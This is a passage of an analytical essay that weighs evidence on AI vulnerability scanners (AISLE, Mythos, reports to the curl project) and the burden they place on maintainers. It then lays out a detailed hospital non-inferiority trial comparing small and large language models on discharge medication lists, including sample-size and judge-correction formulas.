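In June 2026, Fort made a broader case in *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. He claimed that AISLE matches Mythos at finding flaws, though not at exploiting them or at general reasoning. His evidence is the public record of flaws that maintainers have confirmed:

| Program | AISLE | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, April 2026 release | 5 | 1, which AISLE had also reported |
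| FreeBSD, March and April 2026 | 3 | 3 |

OpenSSL encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. AISLE and Anthropic found the same flaw, which AISLE had reported 63 days before the release. AISLE found its three FreeBSD flaws after the project had repaired the ones Anthropic showcased, so Anthropic's earlier search had not found every flaw.

Fort also reports that AISLE's system found 20 of the 23 flaws that OpenSSL disclosed in three releases from September 2025 to April 2026. Fifteen of the 20 came from the first two releases, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Those 15 show that AISLE's system works, but only the April release allows any comparison with Mythos.

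Maintainers' confirmations are better evidence than AISLE's own judgement, since AISLE had no say in the verdicts. But a count of confirmed flaws depends on how long a company searched, how much it spent and which programs it chose. The count also leaves out rejected reports, so a system that sent ten wrong reports for every right one could have the same total as a system that sent no wrong reports.

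Fort cites a tally by the University of California, Berkeley, as independent support. It ranks AISLE first in three of eight categories, including total confirmed flaws, but it has the same problem because it is also based on public CVEs.

AISLE's record also provides little evidence about small models, because its production system uses a range of models, including Anthropic's. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* describes a mix of proprietary models and open ones that AISLE trained further. The evidence supports the claim that a good system with widely available models can compete with a system built around Mythos. Nobody has published AISLE's results with only its small models, so the contribution of the larger ones is unknown.

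Another Semgrep result counts against a large advantage for Mythos, at least on flaws that let one user reach another user's data. In *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos ranked 15th of 17 setups by the share of known flaws it found, and an open model did better for $4.29 a run. However, a model judge graded Mythos while fixed matching graded the others, and Mythos ran in a product that looks for many kinds of flaws at once.

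### Two scans of curl

The clearest figures on false alarms come from Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he describes a May 2026 report for which someone with access to Mythos scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. It considered another an ordinary bug and rejected the other three because curl's documentation already described the behaviour.

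According to the report, the model checked every finding against the source code before recording it. This check passed four claims that the experts did not accept as vulnerabilities, which is consistent with the limits of self-review described earlier.

Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools at finding flaws. In the previous eight to ten months, AI tools from AISLE and others had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl and had found probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. But he noted that these tools had started when curl had more flaws and some were easier to find. He also praised the report's list of about 20 ordinary bugs, which contained hardly any false alarms.

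Anthropic later started a service that scans important open-source programs. On 5 November 2026, it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The table compares the team's verdicts on the two sets of claims.

| Verdict | Mythos scan, May | Anthropic's service, November |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 |
| Total claims | 5 | 45 |

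Only 11% of the November reports described a vulnerability, but 91% described a real problem in the code. The team had become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, which lowered the first figure. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often presented bugs as vulnerabilities. One of the four wrong claims had the issue backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

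Anthropic has not said which model the service uses, so the November results cannot measure the performance of Mythos or any other particular model. They show that a scanner can be good at finding defects and still judge their importance badly. A pipeline that escalates every claimed vulnerability to an expert would escalate all 45 of these reports.

The May scan also missed many flaws. Axios reported in late June that AISLE had found six of 18 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in curl and Mythos Preview had found one. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) reported that another 22 were awaiting release in October, one of them of high severity. Some of these may be in code that the project added after the scan. The six-to-one count compares months of work by AISLE with what may have been a single scan, so it does not show which system would find more with equal effort.

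### Epoch AI's assessment

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is the most useful outside review of the dispute. It found strong evidence that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting known flaws. The evidence was much less clear for finding flaws, the ability AISLE claims to match.

After Anthropic released Mythos to its partners, the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 major organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The model may have caused much of the rise, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give an earlier model the same code and budget.

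Epoch AI took the curl result as a sign that other AI systems were already very good at finding flaws. It suggested that Mythos's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. Cloudflare reported few false alarms, and Stenberg said the same about the ordinary bugs in his report, though not about the five claimed vulnerabilities.

Epoch AI attributes the low rate of false alarms partly to the model's ability to demonstrate that a flaw is real. This demonstration works as an execution check, so a model that can produce one supplies its own strong verifier. A cheaper model that can recognise a flaw but not demonstrate it needs a person or another system to confirm its reports. The effects of checking and capability are hard to separate here, because a more capable model can also build better checks.

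### The maintainers' share of the cost

The prices quoted for these systems exclude the work of the maintainers, who do the final verification. Early AI-written reports to curl were often invented, but Stenberg says such reports had practically disappeared by spring 2026. The problem now is a large volume of mostly accurate reports, many of them hundreds of lines long and about situations that users are unlikely to encounter.

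The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 because of the workload. In October, they began handling less serious flaws in public, partly hoping that others would share the work. They took several days to reach a first verdict on Anthropic's 45 claims, and 11 of the reported bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. He said the project might reconsider its participation if future reports were equally trivial.

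A cheap scanner can therefore reduce its owner's costs by leaving more work to the people who check its findings. An organisation that scans its own software pays for both the scanning and the checking, so it can see whether the cheaper model saves money overall. When an outside company scans a volunteer project, its accounts include only the cost of the model calls, not the volunteers' time. AISLE limited this burden in its FreeBSD scan by reviewing its best 30 to 40 findings before reporting any. That review also took expert time, but AISLE does not say how much.

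## A trial that would test the claim

None of the experiments so far combines real cases, independent expert grading and all four scores needed to separate the effect of the checks from that of the model. A hospital could run a trial that does, using discharge letters. These letters list the medicines a patient should take at home, and a wrong dose or a missing drug can do serious harm. Each entry has the same parts (drug, dose, route and frequency), so experts can grade a medication list more easily than a whole clinical note.

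Every system in the trial receives the letter as the doctor wrote it, the patient's earlier medication history, the inpatient drug chart and the medical record. It corrects any errors it finds and returns a final medication list. The letter counts as a failure if this list contains an error that could harm the patient, whether the doctor or the system made it. The systems work on copies of past letters, so they can all process the same letters and no patient's treatment depends on their output.

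The trial has to look for missing drugs as well as wrong doses. Onatade, Sawieres and colleagues reviewed 509 discharge prescriptions at a London hospital and found ten errors (*The incidence and severity of errors in pharmacist-written discharge medication orders*, 2017). Nine were missing drugs and one was an unnecessary second antibiotic, so a trial that looked only at doses would have missed all ten.

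### Five arms

| Arm | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Small model alone | Writes one list per letter |
| Small model with checks | Writes a list, which the checks accept, return for revision or reject |
| Large model alone | Writes one list per letter |
| Large model with checks | Goes through the same checks, with the same limits |
| Large model with the pipeline's budget | Writes as many lists as the small model's pipeline could have paid for and returns the most common entry for each drug |

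In both checked arms, a program compares every drug and dose with the drug chart and a table of permitted doses. A model judge then reads the record to decide whether each difference is deliberate. The generator may revise a rejected list twice, after which the letter goes to a pharmacist.

The fifth arm helps separate the effect of the checks from the effect of spending more. With a limit of three rounds, the small model takes about two on average to write and check a note. At the prices Fatehi and colleagues report, that costs as much as about two dozen GPT-4.1 drafts. The large model in this arm is also allowed to send the pharmacist as many letters as the small pipeline does, choosing those on which its attempts disagree most.

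The experts also grade the original letters, which shows whether the trial can detect a difference. Pharmacists wrote the London prescriptions, and only 2% contained an error. With such letters, a system that changed nothing would leave errors in 2% and could tie with a capable one. Doctors' letters leave more to correct. Onatade and colleagues cite a British study in which 20.4% of doctors' discharge prescriptions contained at least one error. A system that fully corrected nine in ten of the faulty prescriptions and added no errors would leave about 2% with an error.

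### How much worse is acceptable

An ordinary significance test checks whether two systems differ. If it finds no significant difference, the systems may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to detect one. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,347 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had help from a language model and 2.0% of the others. The difference was not significant, but the paper warns against reading this as evidence of equal safety, because the trial had no preset limit on how much worse results with the model could be and still count as equally safe.

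A non-inferiority trial sets that limit, called the margin. The new treatment passes only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely on the acceptable side of the margin. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains the method in a draft, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), and the US Food and Drug Administration has also published guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016). Both documents are about medicines, but the reasoning also applies to software.

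Suppose the hospital allows the small pipeline a harmful-error rate up to one percentage point higher than the large model's. If the large model makes harmful errors in 2% of letters, the small pipeline could make them in nearly 3%, a relative increase of almost 50%. *Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales* warns that a fixed margin can hide a large relative increase in harm when the harm is rare. If the large model's rate were 0.5%, the same margin would allow three times as many errors. The hospital should therefore limit the relative increase too.

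EMA expects a clinical justification for the margin. If a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a meaningful loss, the agency wants the sponsor to admit that rather than choose a margin the trial can meet. The sponsor also cannot justify a wider margin by pointing to other advantages it expects from the new treatment. A small model's advantages in privacy or price therefore need their own test and do not excuse additional dosing errors.

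### Independent graders

Pharmacists and doctors who had no part in building the systems should grade the lists, because the pipeline's own verifier would count every error it missed as a success. For each letter, two pharmacists separately write the correct list before they see any system's answer, and a third settles their disagreements. They then grade the systems' lists in random order, without knowing which system wrote each one.

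Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, came close to this design at a Dutch hospital. Two clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries, one by GPT-4o and one by a physician, without knowing which was which. Total quality scores did not differ, but both raters trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's. An average quality score can hide a difference that matters to the people who use the summaries, which is a reason to count harmful errors directly.

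Careless grading is especially dangerous in a non-inferiority trial. Random grading mistakes shrink the measured difference between good and bad systems, which makes a worse system more likely to pass.

The answer format can also affect the result. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared how well ChatGPT and two intensive care specialists predicted a complication of bleeding around the brain. ChatGPT passed in all three phases of the illness, but it no longer passed in the first phase when the researchers reduced its probabilities to the four categories the specialists had used. All five arms should return their lists in the same format, chosen beforehand.

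### Real letters, and all of them

The letters should come from ordinary hospital work, with errors at their usual rate. A test built from known errors cannot show how many false alarms a system would raise in practice. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, for example, used 91 error scenarios written into 40 invented cases.

Tests at the natural error rate are feasible. *Natural Language Processing for Enhanced Clinical Decision Support in Allergy Verification* tested a program on 80,917 real prescriptions, of which 103 conflicted with a recorded allergy. The program caught 78 conflicts, missed 25 and raised 19 false alarms. Because it agreed with human reviewers on 99.95% of prescriptions despite missing about a quarter of the conflicts, the proposed trial should report missed errors separately from overall accuracy.

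The natural rate also depends on the hospital and on what counts as an error. *Medication Discrepancies in Discharge Summaries and Associated Risk Factors for Elderly Patients* cites studies that found medication errors in roughly 10% to 40% of discharge documents. The hospital should measure its own rate on practice letters before it sets the trial's size.

Every eligible letter then stays in the analysis. Mehri and colleagues left out six cases in which the software failed to produce a summary, although a doctor would have had to write those by hand. Statistical methods for missing data do not solve this problem. They usually assume that whether a result is missing is unrelated to how good it would have been, but a model may refuse or fail on exactly the letters it would have got wrong.

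If a system refuses a letter or its checks reject one, a pharmacist writes the list, and the result counts for that arm. The hospital also caps the share of letters each arm may send to the pharmacist, say at 10%. Without this cap, a pipeline could pass by rejecting nearly every letter.

The pharmacist's help can still make a weak pipeline look strong. The EMA describes the same problem in drug trials, where patients on the weaker treatment may take more additional medicine and end up doing as well as the others. A further analysis should score the last draft of each rejected letter as if the hospital had sent it, to show how much of the result came from the pharmacist.

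In the main comparison, the small pipeline is not allowed to escalate letters to the large model, because it would then get credit for the large model's work. The hospital can calculate the results of escalation afterwards, since the large model will have processed every letter.

### Weights for harm

The trial should count a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner as a more serious error than a missing painkiller. Onatade and colleagues had a physician and a pharmacist separately rate the possible harm of each error on a standard scale. When a diabetic patient's regular blood-sugar medicine was missing from the list, the pharmacist expected temporary harm and the physician expected none. The trial needs a rule for disagreements like this, such as taking the more serious rating.

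The main test counts every error that could cause at least temporary harm. A second score gives more weight to worse errors. The hospital has to fix the weights before anyone sees the results, because the choice of weights can decide which system wins. Suppose that, per 1,000 letters, one system leaves 12 errors that could cause temporary harm, while another leaves five such errors and one that could cause permanent harm. If temporary harm counts 10 points and permanent harm 100, the first system does better, with 120 points to 150. If permanent harm counts 50, the second does better, with 100 points to 120.

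Actual harm to patients would be a more convincing outcome, but it is too rare for a trial of this size. Later calculations for the Kenyan trial suggested that it would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

### A fair contest between the models

The trial should classify each pipeline by the largest model it calls. If the judge is a large model, a good result supports pairing a small generator with a large verifier, but is of little use to a hospital that wants to run everything on its own machines. The cost of each arm should include the judge, the hardware and the pharmacist's time.

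When a trial tests whether a new treatment is as good as an existing one, the European Medicines Agency usually wants the comparator to be the best available treatment. In this trial, that would be the strongest large model the hospital could buy when the trial begins. Beating an older model may show only that models have improved.

Each team also gets the same practice letters and the same number of expert hours, which it can spend on instructions, examples or further training. Otherwise the trial may measure which team put more work into its system. The teams then freeze their models, instructions and thresholds before they receive the test letters.

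Finally, the hospital repeats the test at a second site or on letters from a later period, because rules that fit one hospital's abbreviations and drug list may fail elsewhere. A result from a single week, like the Dutch one, cannot show whether they do. If the second sample is too small for its own non-inferiority test, it can show only whether performance drops sharply.

### How many letters

Suppose first that each arm processes different letters. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true failure rates of the two systems and *δ* the margin. If the systems are in fact equally good, the number of letters needed in each arm is

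*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *δ*²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a one-sided 2.5% level, so a system exactly one point worse would pass 2.5% of the time. The value 0.84 gives 80% power, which is an 80% chance that an equally good system passes. With failure rates of 2% and a margin of one point, *n* is 7.85 × 0.0392 / 0.0001, or about 3,080 letters per arm.

This number is sensitive to the assumptions. A margin of half a percentage point would require about 12,300 letters per arm. If the margin stays at one point but the small pipeline really fails on 2.5% of letters, an 80% chance of passing requires about 13,800 per arm, because the true difference in failure rates is then only half a point below the margin.

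Giving both systems the same letters reduces the number. Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, describe the statistics for a study in which each stroke patient had one ward round by video and another in person on the same day. When the same cases go through both arms, letters on which both systems succeed or both fail contribute nothing to the difference. Only the share *d* of letters on which exactly one system fails matters, and for two equally good systems the formula becomes

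*n* = 7.85 × *d* / *δ*²

If the systems fail independently, *d* is 3.92% and the trial again needs about 3,080 letters, but each letter is now used in both arms. If half of each system's failures are on letters where the other also fails, *d* falls to 2%. The last column of the table uses Nam's test, which is standard for such data. It is more cautious because it calculates the uncertainty as if the new system were exactly one point worse.

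| Failures that the two systems share | Exactly one system fails | Letters, simple formula | Letters, Nam's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those expected by chance | 3.92% | 3,080 | 3,200 |
| Half | 2.00% | 1,570 | 1,790 |
| Three-quarters | 1.00% | 790 | 1,100 |

Planners need an estimate of *d* before the trial. *Clinical Validation of Multiparametric Ultrasound for Detecting Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer* took its estimate of 10% from two earlier studies and calculated that it needed 350 patients for a five-point margin. The hospital can estimate *d* from its practice letters. The EMA warns that adjusting the sample size during a trial can substantially raise the chance of passing an inferior treatment. The hospital should also add some letters to allow for doctors who repeat the same mistake.

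There are enough letters for the trial, since the London hospital's pharmacy processed 2,600 to 3,000 discharge prescriptions a month. Expert time is scarcer. If two pharmacists each spent ten minutes on each letter, grading 1,790 letters would take them about 600 hours in total. The paired design can also reduce this work. If two systems return identical lists for a letter, both are right or both are wrong, so experts don't need to grade that letter to measure the difference between the systems. If the lists differ on 30% of letters, experts would need to grade about 540, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate the overall failure rates.

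Very serious errors need a separate calculation, because the trial may find none. If the true rate is *x*, the probability of seeing none in *n* letters is (1 − *x*)^*n*. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence, roughly 3/*n*. The Optum pipeline accepted 188 notes without a critical error, by its own judge's count. Even if clinicians had confirmed that count, the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%, or one note in 63. It would take about 3,000 accepted letters with no such error to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,000.

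### Whether a model judge could do the grading

Replacing the experts with a model judge would make the trial much cheaper, but researchers often do little to test such judges against experts. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, with a median of two human evaluators. Thirteen involved no human experts, and only eight tested the judge for a specific bias.

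*AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark on appeal court judgments, had four legal experts review 50 cases to validate its automated judge. On one measure, agreement between the judge and the experts had a kappa of 0.452, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The paper calls this substantial, but statisticians usually call it moderate. Fifty cases are also too few to measure rare mistakes, since an error that occurs in 2% of cases would appear about once.

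Models that agree well with clinicians overall may not do so on medicines. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* found that models reproduced clinicians' ratings of discharge summaries well but did worse on the section about medication changes, the part this trial would grade.

Experts can correct for a judge's known error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

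true accuracy = (share the judge passes + catch rate − 1) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a judge catches 80% of wrong lists and rejects 10% of right ones. If 98% of the lists are right, it passes only 88.6% of all lists, and the formula recovers the true figure: (0.886 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.98. Without the correction, using this judge would shrink every measured difference between systems by 30%. A pipeline that was 1.2 points worse than the large model would appear 0.84 points worse and could seem to be within the margin.

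The correction needs the judge's error rates for each arm separately, because judges often miss more of a strong model's mistakes. Estimating those rates takes graded examples of wrong lists, and 1,000 graded letters with a 2% failure rate would include only about 20. If the judge caught 16 of those, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Experts could add more wrong lists to the sample, but these should be mistakes the systems really made, since artificial errors are often easier to catch.

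Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of expert grades used directly. If 98% of the answers being graded are correct, their condition requires the judge to grade more than 98% of the correct answers and more than 98% of the incorrect ones accurately. None of the seven judges they tested on a set of human preferences was accurate enough to beat direct grading on that set, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark. For this trial, experts should do the grading, and a model judge could help them find the relevant passages in the record.

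### What each result would mean

Before the trial begins, the hospital should publish how it will interpret every possible result. It tests the small pipeline first against the large model alone, then against the large model with the same budget, and finally against the large model with the same checks. It runs each test only if the small pipeline passed the previous one. This fixed order keeps the chance of any false pass at 2.5%, whereas three separate tests would give a weak system three chances to pass by luck.

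In the table, "passes" means that the confidence interval for the additional failures lies entirely below one percentage point and that the pipeline stayed within its limit for the pharmacist.

| Version of the claim | Supported if the small pipeline | Support is limited if | Refuted for this task if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked against unchecked | Passes against the large model alone | The small model also passes without checks, so they were not needed, or the pipeline passes only with the pharmacist's help | The whole interval lies above one point |
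| Equal resources | Passes against the large model with the same budget | It passes only when the cost of hardware or the pharmacist's time is left out | The whole interval lies above one point |
| Equal checks | Passes against the large model with the same checks | The verifier is itself a large model, or the result does not hold at the second site | The whole interval lies above one point |

If the interval includes one percentage point, the trial is inconclusive. Suppose the trial uses 1,790 letters and the large model fails on 33 of them, 18 of which the small pipeline also gets wrong. Under Nam's test, the small pipeline passes if it fails on 38 letters in total. With 39 failures, it does not pass, but the hospital has not shown that it is unacceptably worse either and would need a larger trial to find out.
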